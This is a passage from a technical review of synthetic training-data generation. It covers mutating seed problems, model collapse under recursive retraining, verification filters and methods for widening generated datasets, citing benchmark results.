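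They also tried eight ways of changing the answers without changing the questions or the teacher, including using different sampling temperatures, choosing the answers that differed most from one another, asking the teacher to answer as invented characters, and keeping wrong answers. In mathematics, the average effect of each method across all budgets was between −0.99 and +0.35 percentage points. Answering in character made the physics answers more varied, raising the average distance between them from 0.48 to 0.55 (on a scale from 0 to 1), but the student's best score fell by 0.84 points.

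Removing the correctness filter in physics raised the share of wrong answers in the training data from 3.3% to 43.2%, yet the student's best score rose by 0.31 points. The filter had also been removing questions that the teacher could rarely answer, so these returned to the data. When Guo and colleagues restricted the unfiltered data to the questions that had survived the filter, 15.4% of the answers were wrong and the best score was 0.51 points below the filtered version, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The returning questions may have made up for the extra errors, much as unfiltered problems seemed to in the FLAMES experiment. In both cases the students learned from full written solutions, which can contain useful steps even when the final answer is wrong. A wrong reference answer used in reinforcement learning contains no such steps.

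### Fresh variants during reinforcement learning

The strongest results in favour of variants come from SvS, in which a model writes new problems from its own correct solutions and keeps the original answers. Liang and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same seed problems. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks for the two smaller models and nine for the largest. MATH-12k and DAPO-17k contain roughly 12,000 and 17,000 problems.

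| Model | Seeds | Seeds alone | Seeds and variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | MATH-12k | 54.8 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | MATH-12k | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | MATH-12k | 54.8 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | DAPO-17k | 58.6 | 57.9 |

The first three rows show gains of 2.4 to 2.9 points. They cover two model families, so Qwen's likely memorisation of MATH-500 probably doesn't fully explain the gains.

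The gains were larger on Pass@32, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 32 attempts. For the largest model trained on DAPO-17k, variants raised Pass@32 from 52.5% to 70.8% on the 2024 AIME and from 42.4% to 65.2% on the 2025 AIME. The variety of the model's answers fell during ordinary training, as it usually does, but stayed roughly steady under SvS.

SvS also gives the model more practice, so Liang and colleagues tested whether extra practice alone would have the same effect. In one run, they continued ordinary training until the model had seen as many problems and solutions as under SvS. In another, they gave it a second round of attempts at the seed problems it found hard. The table shows averages over six difficult benchmarks, with and without the two AIME contests.

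| Training on DAPO-17k | Pass@1, all six | Pass@1, without AIME | Pass@32, all six | Pass@32, without AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.5 | 19.1 | 44.6 | 43.1 |
| Ordinary, for longer | 24.6 | 21.2 | 46.3 | 43.2 |
| Extra attempts at hard seeds | 21.7 | 18.7 | 50.9 | 46.7 |
| Variants of easier seeds | 22.8 | 19.4 | 42.8 | 39.5 |
| Variants of hard seeds (SvS) | 27.9 | 22.0 | 53.1 | 45.6 |

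On all six benchmarks, SvS is the best method by both measures. Longer training accounts for 2.1 of its 5.4-point gain in pass@1, and extra attempts at hard seeds account for 6.3 of its 8.5-point gain in pass@32. Without the AIME contests, SvS beats longer training by only 0.8 points in pass@1, and extra attempts at hard seeds beat it by 1.1 points in pass@32. The AIME results deserve some caution because Liang and colleagues used them to choose which saved version of each model to report. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the choice could easily favour a version that scored well by luck.

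The answer format may be another reason for the weaker results outside AIME. The DAPO-17k seeds and their variants have only whole-number answers. So does AIME, but many other benchmarks do not. With DAPO-17k seeds, SvS lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 87.0% to 75.6% and on a set of Chinese university entrance questions from 78.7% to 62.9%. Liang and colleagues attribute these drops to the answer format. If they are right, the seeds were too narrow in this respect even though there were 17,000 of them, and training on their variants made the student worse at problems with other kinds of answers.

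Adding 8,000 seeds with other kinds of answer repaired the damage, raising accuracy on MATH-500 to 88.6% and the average over nine benchmarks to 62.8%, the highest of any run. Liang and colleagues did not report ordinary training on this larger set, so the gain over the earlier 58.6% combines the effects of the variants and the 8,000 new seeds. With MATH-12k, whose answers take many forms, SvS raised pass@32 on all six difficult benchmarks, by 16.0 points on average. This result is probably the best evidence for the method, although the tests of extra practice used only DAPO-17k.

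Some of the benefit may come from rewarding the model for writing good variants. When Liang and colleagues kept only 20% of the problem-writing examples, the model did about as well on benchmarks with whole-number answers but much worse on the others. A developer who bought the same variants from another source might therefore see less improvement.

### Small edits with a new label

Counterfactual edits have been studied for longer, with more mixed results. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) paid people to change film reviews just enough to reverse their sentiment, and to make similar edits to pairs of sentences in a test of logical inference. Classifiers trained on the original texts did badly on the edited ones, and vice versa. Training on both fixed the problem. But the edited training and test texts came from the same editing process, so this did not show that the classifiers would do better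 on text from elsewhere.

Huang, Liu and Bowman tested that in the same year with the edited inference data. Their models generalised no better than models trained on the same amount of unedited data, and were sometimes less robust on difficult examples. Joshi and He (2022) proposed that this happens because an edit teaches a classifier that the changed words matter, but can also teach it to ignore useful words that editors tend to leave alone. If editors reverse a review by changing "gripping" to "tedious", the classifier may learn to rely on adjectives and overlook "I have already booked to see it again". More edits of the same type would strengthen this reliance, and only a wider range of edits would correct it.

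Liu, Bader and Kim (2025), in *Does Feasibility Matter?*, also found that results depend on what the edit changes, though they worked with images and kept the original labels. They altered only the background, colour or texture in photographs of pets, aircraft and cars. Some edits were plausible, such as putting a Yorkshire terrier on a lake shore, and others were not, such as putting the same dog on an oil rig. They then fine-tuned an image classifier, using five edited images for every real one and the same number of training steps in each run. Training on real images alone gave an average accuracy of 90.8%.

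| Feature changed | Edited images alone, plausible / implausible | Real and edited images, plausible / implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 92.0 / 91.4 | 92.4 / 92.5 |
| Colour | 89.0 / 89.1 | 90.9 / 90.5 |
| Texture | 88.8 / 87.6 | 90.7 / 90.6 |

New backgrounds helped whether or not they were realistic. New colours and textures made almost no difference when used with real images and lowered accuracy when used without them. An aircraft's background gives little information about its model, so varying the background stops the classifier from relying on it. Colour and texture, however, can help identify the class. New backgrounds helped much more on a dataset designed so that classifiers confuse the type of bird with the scenery behind it, raising accuracy by 7.2 points for plausible scenes and 8.8 points for implausible ones.

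Liu and colleagues also varied the number of edited aircraft images from one to five per real image. Background edits helped at every ratio. Small numbers of colour and texture edits raised accuracy slightly, but accuracy fell as more were added. The best number of variants per seed therefore depends on the operator, even with the same seeds and student.

### Why some studies find gains and others find limits

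Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Adding variants to a fixed set of seeds usually gives the student more examples, more training, or both, so a comparison with the seeds alone can't isolate the effect of the variants. Whether Guo and colleagues' evolved questions gave better results depended on whether the other student received the same number of examples. With SvS, longer training and extra attempts at hard seeds reproduced much of the gain. A developer deciding whether to generate variants should compare them with the simplest other use of the same amount of compute, which may be generating more answers to existing questions.

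None of these experiments compares the options at equal cost. A new real question helps more than another answer to an old one when each counts as one example, but an expert may have to write and check the question, while the answer needs only a call to the teacher. If a seed costs as much as a thousand variants, the variants could still be the better purchase, at least until their returns have fallen a long way. This argument does not favour the evolved questions, which cost more to make than additional answers to the originals and also produced a worse student.

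The breadth of the seeds matters at least as much. SvS started from at least 12,000 problems, and Wang and colleagues' best set started from every problem in GSM8K. Seeds like these already contain most kinds of problem in the test, so variants can help without adding new kinds, by giving the student more practice on those it has seen but can't yet solve reliably. A seed set of seven word problems or 12 drawings lacks most of the kinds the student needs, and more practice on the few it contains can't make up for that.

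Variants may also do better in some studies because of the form of training. SvS keeps producing problems that the student solves only some of the time, which are the ones reinforcement learning can use. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the questions were fixed in advance and the student copied a teacher's solutions, so each new answer to an old question could show it another way of solving the problem. That may be why repeated answers were hard to outperform there. No experiment described here uses the same variants in both forms of training, so this explanation is a guess.

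The result can depend entirely on what the mutation operator changes. Variation helps when it affects something that differs between test problems but should not affect the answer, such as the background of a photograph or the price of a pen. Training on a thousand new prices will help a student model that makes mistakes on unfamiliar prices, but not one that handles any price and has never seen a discount. A developer can find out which kind of student they have only by testing it on problems from other seeds.

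## What happens when variants become the next seeds

Most of the variants described so far are one step away from a checked seed. Evol-Instruct and Genetic-Instruct also mutate their own variants, but they use a fixed model, and repeated mutation can keep returning to similar examples. A developer can also repeatedly retrain the generator on its own output and have each new version write the next batch, which can change the model itself.

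### Mutating variants again with the same model

One mutation of seed s draws an example from K(x | s). Two mutations in a row draw from

K²(x | s) = Σ K(x | z) · K(z | s), summed over every intermediate example z,

and longer chains follow the same pattern. A chain can therefore reach examples that no single mutation could, such as a pens problem with both a discount and change from a £20 note. But a chain gains nothing from a step that takes it back to an example it has already visited.

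Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, measured how often this happens. They used programs that steer an agent around a grid, written in a language of 17 instructions. At each step, a language model received the current program and wrote a changed version, which replaced it if valid. Nothing else decided which programs survived, so any pattern had to come from the operator. They ran 150 chains, one for each combination of 50 prompt wordings and three starting programs. Each chain used Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and ran for 300 accepted mutations.

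They counted distinct programs and distinct structures, where a structure is a program with its particular tests, directions and actions left out. For example, "If there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" has the structure "if [test], [action], otherwise [action]". In 87% of the chains, over 93% of the mutations produced a structure the chain had already visited. The median chain visited about ten structures in 300 steps. Most of the changes only swapped one action or direction for another.

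For comparison, a classical random operator, which picks a point in the program and replaces everything below it with random code, produced about 143 structures per chain, so the language allowed plenty of variety. Four of the prompts were then repeated 30 times each from one starting program.

| Instruction to the model | Distinct programs in 300 steps | Distinct structures |
|---|---|---|
| Include "exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
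| Make "minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| Produce a program that is "slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| Apply "a small mutation" | 52 | 1.7 |
| None (classical random operator) | About 270 | About 143 |

With the best prompt, the language model explored as widely as the random operator. The structure seldom changed with the other three prompts, which is not very surprising because they ask for small changes. But Gurkan and colleagues found that prompts with similar meanings could give very different results, and only a few of the 50 kept producing new structures. A developer can't tell from a prompt's wording alone whether it will keep producing them.

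The variety of programs also depends on the model. In a test of seven models with the same four prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs with a single structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. Each model ran only once per prompt, so the ranking is uncertain. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. Gurkan and colleagues cite similar behaviour elsewhere. Repeated paraphrasing often alternates between two wordings, and 700 loops that turned pictures into descriptions and back converged on 12 visual themes.

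A small language makes it possible to count structures exactly, which nobody can do for word problems. It also has some clear limits as a guide to training data:

- Two programs with the same structure can behave in opposite ways. Swapping the two actions in the example above gives an agent that walks into walls. Gurkan and colleagues did not measure behaviour, so some of the repeated structures may have been useful variety.
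- Language models have seen far more Python and English than this language, and may vary them more freely.
- Each chain kept only its latest program. A training set usually keeps every generation and starts from many seeds, so its variety doesn't depend on where one chain ends up.
- Most chains ran out of new programs only after 50 to 100 steps, whereas Evol-Instruct takes four.

The experiment also did not train a student model, but it shows that a long chain can produce hundreds of valid examples with almost no new structure. Developers should therefore measure how much new structure appears before relying on extra rounds for coverage. Several systems for evolving programs already keep an archive of varied examples to counter this problem.

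### How label errors build up

Suppose each mutation has a probability ε of making the label wrong, the variant inherits its parent's label, and nothing corrects a mistake later. The share of wrong labels after t steps is

1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ.

With ε at 3%, 14% of examples are wrong after five steps and 26% after ten. A training set with equal numbers of examples from all five generations has a lower error rate, 8.6%, because the earlier generations have fewer errors.

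Evol-Instruct and Genetic-Instruct solve every variant afresh, so a wrong answer does not pass to the next generation, but a faulty question still can. For example, if one rewrite of the 12-pen question limits customers to ten pens, the next rewrite can add a discount and keep the contradiction.

Filtering after every step can keep the error rate low, but only if each step gives a new chance to catch each mistake. The filter from the earlier example accepts 70% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones. If its decisions are independent from one step to the next, the error rate settles at about 0.5%. But if it accepts 10% of wrong labels because it can't detect one type of mistake in ten, an example with such a mistake passes every time, while a correct one has a 30% chance of rejection at each step.

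| Steps | No filter | Filter with independent decisions | Filter with a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 0.5% | 30.5% |

The last column assumes that when the filter misses a mistake, it also misses that mistake's descendants. After ten steps, the filtered data has a higher share of wrong labels than unfiltered data would, because the filter has been selecting for mistakes it can't detect. An audit of the first generation would show no difference between the two filters, so a developer who reuses variants as seeds needs to audit the last generation, ideally with a different kind of check.

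SvS avoids the problem because its variants never become seeds.

### Retraining the generator on its own output

When the student from one round becomes the teacher for the next, the mutation operator changes too. *Model collapse* is the usual name for the damage that can follow. The simplest case is a model that only generates numbers from a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, with variance σ². The developer fits the curve to n numbers by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the sample most probable:

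μ̂ = (1/n) · Σ xⱼ

σ̂² = (1/n) · Σ (xⱼ − μ̂)².

The numbers in a sample lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the fitted variance is a little too small. Its expected value is (1 − 1/n)σ². If the developer draws n new numbers from the fitted curve, throws the old ones away and fits again, the same factor applies again. After t rounds the expected variance is

(1 − 1/n)ᵗ · σ².

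With n = 100, the loss is only 1% per round, but after 100 rounds an average of 37% of the variance is left. That average includes some runs in which the variance grew by chance. In the median run, about 13% is left.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n stops the average variance across runs from shrinking, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses this corrected formula in its main theorem and proves that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and long products of such factors tend to shrink, just as a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original.

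The expected distance between the fitted curve and the original also grows without limit, by the same theorem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that this growth comes from the fitted mean, not from the shrinking variance. The mean moves a little at random in every round and nothing pulls it back. With the corrected formula and n = 100, the mean's typical error after 100 rounds equals the original standard deviation.

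Rare kinds of example disappear sooner. Suppose 1% of a model's word problems involve a discount. A sample of 100 has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no discounts. If the model is retrained on such a sample and simply copies its frequencies, it will never generate a discount problem again. With a fixed generator, the developer could have found one by drawing more variants.

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on a small language model, OPT-125m, which they fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and then on text from its own previous version. Performance fell when each version trained only on generated text, but only slightly when 10% of the original data was kept. Schaeffer and colleagues note that in an earlier version of the experiment, the error rose at first and then levelled off 12.5 to 50% above that of the first model. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition, and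 they found eight in 28 papers, including any increase in error, an unlimited increase, and the loss of rare examples. The last is closest to distribution narrowing, and they take it seriously, although they consider the more dramatic predictions unrealistic.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

The Gaussian loop discards all earlier data in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if the developer keeps it and adds each new batch. They studied linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from several inputs and then supplies the labels for the next model. If C is the test error of the model trained on real data, the error after n rounds is

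C · n when new data replace old data, and

C · (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²) when data accumulate.

The squares appear because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its random errors move the fit 1/i as much as they would if the batch were used alone. They add 1/i² as much to the squared error.

| Rounds | Error with replacement | Error with accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C |
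| 10 | 10C | 1.55C |
| 100 | 100C | 1.63C |
| No limit | No limit | π²/6 · C, or about 1.64C |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters trained on short children's stories. Test error rose from round to round when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when it was added to the earlier data. The larger dataset only partly explained the difference, because models trained on purely synthetic sets of the same growing size still got worse, though more slowly. Keeping data from outside the loop protected the models, and that data did not have to be written by people, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories.

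Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates pictures of faces. The model's error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The pictures kept major differences such as gender but lost minor ones such as glasses, so the distribution narrowed even though all the original photographs remained in the training set.

In *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) show that if every batch stays in the pool, the expected variance of the Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood never falls below 1 − 2/n of the original. Here n is the number of real examples at the start. For n = 100, at least 98% of the variance remains, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacement. This requires no new real data, but the fit never recovers from its initial error because synthetic batches contain no new information about the true curve.

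Full recovery requires fresh real data. In each round, newly added real examples make up some share of the whole pool. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the fitted curve converges to the true one exactly when these shares add up to infinity over all rounds. Any fixed percentage of real data in each batch is enough, even if nobody can tell which examples are real. The percentage can also shrink towards zero if it does so very slowly.

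However, convergence can require an impractical amount of data. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the mean halves when the total data double, as it would with real data alone. If 90% is synthetic, halving the error takes 32 times as much data, and at 99% it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. At these proportions, separating real examples from synthetic ones becomes very valuable. This is easy for someone who makes variants from known seeds and records where each example came from.

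The guarantees also depend on the type of model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) construct families of distributions for which a model fits the real data well, but refitting it once after adding an equal number of synthetic examples has a substantial chance of ruining the fit. They designed these families to produce this failure, so the result rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't suggest that ordinary models behave this way.

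### Retraining on checked data

The loops above train on whatever the model produces. Most developers check generated examples first, and a check adds information from outside the loop. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses the effect of such a check in linear regression. The verifier has an estimate of the correct answer, called its knowledge centre, and accepts a generated example if the label is close enough to that estimate. The verifier's bias is the distance between the knowledge centre and the truth. Its only output to the model being trained is whether each example passed.

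In one round, checking removes labels far from the centre, which reduces the random error left over from the small original dataset. It also pulls the model towards the centre, which adds error if the centre is wrong. One round therefore improves the model if the verifier's bias is small and enough examples pass. The gain is limited even with a perfect verifier and unlimited examples, because the accepted labels still come from the old model and carry part of its error.

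Over many rounds, the pull towards the verifier's knowledge centre dominates. Yi and colleagues prove that the distance between the model and this centre shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, apart from random noise that fades as the batches grow. A stricter verifier gets the model there faster but does not change where it ends up. If the true value of some quantity is 10, the verifier's centre is 11, and each round halves the distance to the centre, the model's estimate converges to 11.

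| Round | Poor starting model | Error | Good starting model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 3 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 10.625 | 0.625 |
| Many | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |

The poor model improves until it is as good as the verifier. The good one improves for one round and then gets worse, although its training data pass the same check in every round. A developer who saw only the first round would have no warning of the decline. If the verifier treats pro rata prices as correct, repeated training will likewise move a model towards answering £8.67 for 13 pens, even if it began by rounding up to whole packs.

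Yi and colleagues tested the theory on a model that generates handwritten digits. They trained it on only 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a verifier rated most realistic. On a measure of image quality where lower is better, the best version scored 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, image quality degraded badly. But the verifier had itself been trained on all 60,000 images, so its selections gave the model indirect access to information from them. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and the weakest made the model worse.

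They also fine-tuned a small language model to summarise news articles and kept the one-eighth of its summaries that best matched human-written ones. The model's score rose over the early rounds and then levelled off. The version without a verifier stayed near its starting score over 15 rounds, so the loop did not collapse in this experiment.

*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies an unbiased verifier, which accepts a generated label if it is within a distance δ of the true one. Even with this verifier, stricter checking does not always help, partly because it leaves fewer examples. Randomness in the generated labels can also be useful. Suppose the true value is 10 and the model's estimate is 11. If the model always answers 11, a verifier that accepts anything from 8 to 12 passes every answer, and retraining changes nothing. If the answers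 vary around 11 with a standard deviation of 3, the verifier passes about 47% of them. The accepted answers average 10.14, because the verifier rejects more answers that are too high than too low.

Too much randomness makes the accepted examples few and noisy, so a moderate amount works best. Sheen and Zhou compare the amount of randomness to the sampling temperature of a language model. They prove that when the check is tight enough relative to this randomness, repeatedly retraining the whole model shrinks its initial error by a constant factor per round.

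These results concern label accuracy more than coverage. Yi and colleagues' proof assumes that filtering leaves the same number of examples in every direction of the input space, which a real filter does not ensure. In the digit experiment, they had to select the best images separately for each digit because digits that were easy to generate would otherwise have dominated the selection. Even within each digit, their verifier rejected more images in styles that were hard for the model to draw.

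Checking answers doesn't prevent this kind of narrowing in language models. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models write new questions over several rounds, while a stronger model checked the answers. On school mathematics, a Llama model improved at skills it already had, such as problems about money, and got worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. These skill levels are statistical estimates from its right and wrong answers. An average score can rise while some skills decline. In a comparison of three other models, questions written in the style of Self-Instruct raised average scores by 0.4 to 0.5 points, compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for human data.

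### One round from fixed seeds

Neither loop occurs when a developer mutates a fixed set of real seeds once, with a fixed teacher. The variants don't change the seeds or the teacher, so Q stays the same. Mistakes in the variants reach the student but not the next batch. If the batch turns out badly, the developer can start again from the same seeds. Luo, Huang and colleagues similarly distinguish collapse from the common practice of training once on data from a stronger model.

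The results on collapse therefore don't imply that such a student will degenerate. In the Gaussian example, one round with n = 100 removes 1% of the variance, and the severe losses come from repeated rounds. Self-Instruct, a mild case of a model training on its own output, greatly improved GPT-3 in one round.

But one round of mutation can lose far more variety than one round of the Gaussian loop. The Gaussian model draws its new sample from the whole fitted curve, while a mutation operator may produce only examples close to its seeds. KinyaMed's 330,000 rows were as narrow as the 165 phrases they came from, even without retraining. Keeping the original data limits the damage in a retraining loop, but it would not have widened that corpus, because the original data were the same 165 phrases.

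## Ways to widen a generated training set

A developer can widen a training set by choosing different seeds, changing the model that writes the variants, or keeping variants more selectively. Most of these methods cost more per example than ordinary mutation. Their gains are hard to compare because some experiments start from three seeds and others from hundreds of thousands.

### Choosing where to mutate

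Instead of picking seeds at random, Jayaraman and colleagues look for them in thinly covered areas:

1. They pass every example in the pool through the student's own embedding layer and reduce the result to two or three numbers, which gives each example a position on a map.
2. They slide a small window over the map and mark the places that contain some examples, but fewer than a threshold such as 10.
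3. They take two examples from opposite sides of a sparse place and average their embeddings.
4. The student turns the average back into rough text.
5. A teacher sees the two examples and the rough text, and writes a complete problem with an answer.

The idea is based on a correlation of 0.81 between the number of training examples in a region and the student's accuracy there. On GSM8K and MATH, with three student models, 500 examples made this way beat 500 made from random seeds in all six comparisons. The gain was 2.1 to 6.2 percentage points in five of them and 26.6 in the sixth, where the random seeds had not improved the student. With 1,000 examples, random seeds did better in one comparison, by 3.6 points, and with 4,500 the gains from the method shrank to between 0.4 and 4.2 points.

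Some of the gain may come from giving the teacher two seeds and a blend of them instead of a single seed, rather than from targeting sparse regions. The method also needs a large pool (here about 400,000 examples). It skips parts of the map with no examples, so it can add examples of a rare kind of problem but is not designed to find a missing one.

A developer needs a list of what belongs in an empty area before filling it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses a list of safety-related features, which are patterns of activity inside a language model. It writes examples for the features that the data does not yet activate, then checks that each example activates its feature. The examples covered 99.74% of the list, while random safety examples on the same budget left a substantial part uncovered. A method should score high when it is tested on the same list it generates examples from, and the result provides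 little evidence about situations outside that list.

A cap on variants per seed, such as KinyaMed's limit of 50 rows, keeps the variants of a few seeds from dominating the set. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) mutated command-line tasks over 15 rounds. In each round, a model extended a task's reference solution, then updated the tests and instructions to match. The task was kept only if the solution passed the tests in a fresh environment. They also capped how many of the next round's seeds could share a parent, category, type of rewrite or generation.

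The system made 37,484 tasks from 639 seeds, about 59 per seed, at roughly $0.05 per task. The balance of subjects hardly changed, with the effective number of domains falling from 11.2 among the seeds to 11.1 in the last round. But this count gives every task the domain of its original seed, so it shows only that no one group of seeds' descendants came to dominate the set. Caps also can't keep very small groups from disappearing. Machine-learning tasks made up 0.3% of the seeds and had dropped out of the counts by the fifth round.

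### Drafting with a base model

To build a chat model, developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, which produces a *base model*, and then train it further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This further training tends to concentrate the model's probability on a few typical answers. A base model keeps more of the variety of the original text but follows instructions poorly and makes more mistakes.

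*BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) uses two models, each for what it does well. A base model takes three seed examples and generates a fourth. An instruction-tuned model then edits each draft separately, correcting errors and ambiguities without changing the theme. In one draft, 45 pupils needed buses that hold 23 each, and the answer was one bus, with the other 22 pupils travelling in the school's van. The instruction-tuned model added that the school has no van and changed the answer to two buses.

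Zhu and colleagues generated 1,000 school mathematics problems in several ways and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on each set. The model scored 21.8% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 26.6% after fine-tuning on 1,000 real GSM8K problems. The drafts in the table come from the base and instruction-tuned versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Model that wrote the drafts | Model that refined them | Student's accuracy |
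|---|---|---|
| Base | None | 22.4% |
| Instruction-tuned | The same model | 25.4% |
| Base | Instruction-tuned Llama | 29.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | GPT-4o | 30.8% |
| Base | GPT-4o | 35.8% |

With the same refiner, base-model drafts led to scores 4.4 or 5.0 points higher than instruction-tuned drafts did. The test had only 500 questions, so chance could account for part of the gap. Refining the base model's drafts made a larger difference, adding 7.4 or 13.4 points. With the 70-billion-parameter models, however, the method did slightly worse than the instruction-tuned model alone on a coding task and on one of two document-based question sets.

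BARE's advantage also depends on having very few seeds. Zhu and colleagues kept the total at 1,000 problems and raised the number of seeds from three to 3,000. Students trained on the instruction-tuned model's problems improved from 17.8% to 33.4%, while the BARE students stayed at around 30 to 37%. The two methods converged at about 100 seeds, so a developer who can write 100 good seeds may not need a base model, at least for a set of this size.

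Prompting for variety was less effective. When GPT-4o wrote the problems as different characters, or was given its earlier problems and told to write something different, the students scored between 17% and 24%. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that diversity prompts gave no consistent gain.

The choice of generator also matters among instruction-tuned models. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, had small models rewrite web pages as mathematics problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions, then trained new models from scratch on the results. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics rewrites, every one by Qwen 3 contained a complete solution, compared with 68% of those by SmolLM2. But in a sample of 10,000, 7,619 of Qwen 3's rewrites opened identically, while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. Averaged over the four formats,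 models trained on SmolLM2's text scored 16.6 on a set of benchmarks, against 14.5 for those trained on Qwen 3's. Variety may not fully explain the difference, because SmolLM2's training had included rewriting tasks.

A larger generator rarely helped. Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters produced no better mathematics rewrites for a 1.2-billion-parameter student than the 1-billion version did. Runs took from eight GPU-days to more than 15 GPU-months, so a developer can often test several small generators with the compute needed for one large one.

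### Selecting under-represented examples

A developer can also generate freely and keep only the examples that add something. The difficulty is defining "something", since measures based on wording and embeddings often reward a new story around an old calculation. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, compare examples by their gradients. An example's gradient is the direction in which training on it would push a model's weights. If θ stands for the weights, ℓ for the model's loss and z for a training example, one small training step on z lowers the loss on another example z′ by an amount roughly proportional to

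∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(z′; θ).

Two examples with similar gradients therefore give the model much the same lesson, whatever their wording. Jung and colleagues compute the gradients with a half-billion-parameter model and compress each one to 1,024 numbers. They then repeat three steps:

1. They group the existing examples into clusters with similar gradients, using one cluster for every hundred examples.
2. A language model sees five examples from the pool and writes new ones.
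3. A new example joins the pool only if it falls into one of the smaller half of the clusters.

For mathematics, a second model solves each new problem three times, and at least two answers must agree. A wrong answer can also produce an unusual gradient, so without this check, selecting for rarity could favour faulty examples.

Like any filter, this one can't supply examples that the generator never writes, but each rare example it keeps may appear in a later prompt and lead to others. It also wastes computation, because the system has to generate an example and compute its gradient before rejecting it, and most new examples presumably fall into large clusters.

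Jung and colleagues tested what kind of variety matters by generating two pools of 100,000 mathematics problems. One used many seeds and few personas (descriptions of people that the generator works into the problem), and the other used few seeds and many personas. The scores are average accuracies on seven unfamiliar benchmarks, as a percentage of the accuracy a model reached with a separate pool of 1.5 million problems.

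| Seeds | Personas | Score with 10,000 problems | Score with 50,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 54.8 | 63.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 38.2 | 42.1 |

Training on 10,000 problems from the pool with many seeds worked better than training on 50,000 from the pool with few. A Vendi score based on embeddings ranked the pools in the wrong order at both sizes, while one based on gradients ranked them correctly. Across all the mathematics sets of 100,000 problems, the gradient score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance on the unfamiliar benchmarks, compared with 0.75 for the embedding score.

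Jung and colleagues also tested how well each method scales. With ordinary prompting, students stopped improving at about 50,000 to 100,000 examples. Personas helped below 5,000 examples, then levelled off at about the same score. With gradient selection, performance kept improving beyond 100,000 examples. The final mathematics set had a million problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on it averaged 75.3% on seven benchmarks. A model of the same size trained on a much larger teacher's solutions averaged 72.8%. Because the million-problem set was generated from 94,000 examples, the result is good evidence that selection can extend a broad seed set, but much weaker evidence about what selection could do with a hundred seeds.

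### An archive of learnable problems

*DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) selects problems for both variety and difficulty during reinforcement learning. It keeps an archive of problems divided by setting, such as work, science and recreation. Each problem has a learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the student solves it. The score peaks when the student succeeds half the time and is zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

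The system picks a high-scoring problem and a setting whose problems score poorly, and the student model rewrites the problem for that setting. The new version enters the archive only if it beats the problem already there. Two other operators can add an irrelevant sentence or change the mathematics and the answer. To guard against drift, the system picks heavily mutated problems less often, rejects rewrites that are too close to the parent's wording, and regularly replaces some of the archive with original seeds.

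The seeds were templates for school mathematics problems, and the student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The first three score columns use the same family of templates, and the harder versions add one or two clauses.

| Training | Standard | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 77.4 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| New numbers in random templates | 85.4 | 63.4 | 51.6 | 62.6 |
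| New numbers, with the archive | 87.6 | 64.2 | 46.4 | 63.2 |
| New settings, with the archive | 94.1 | 84.1 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
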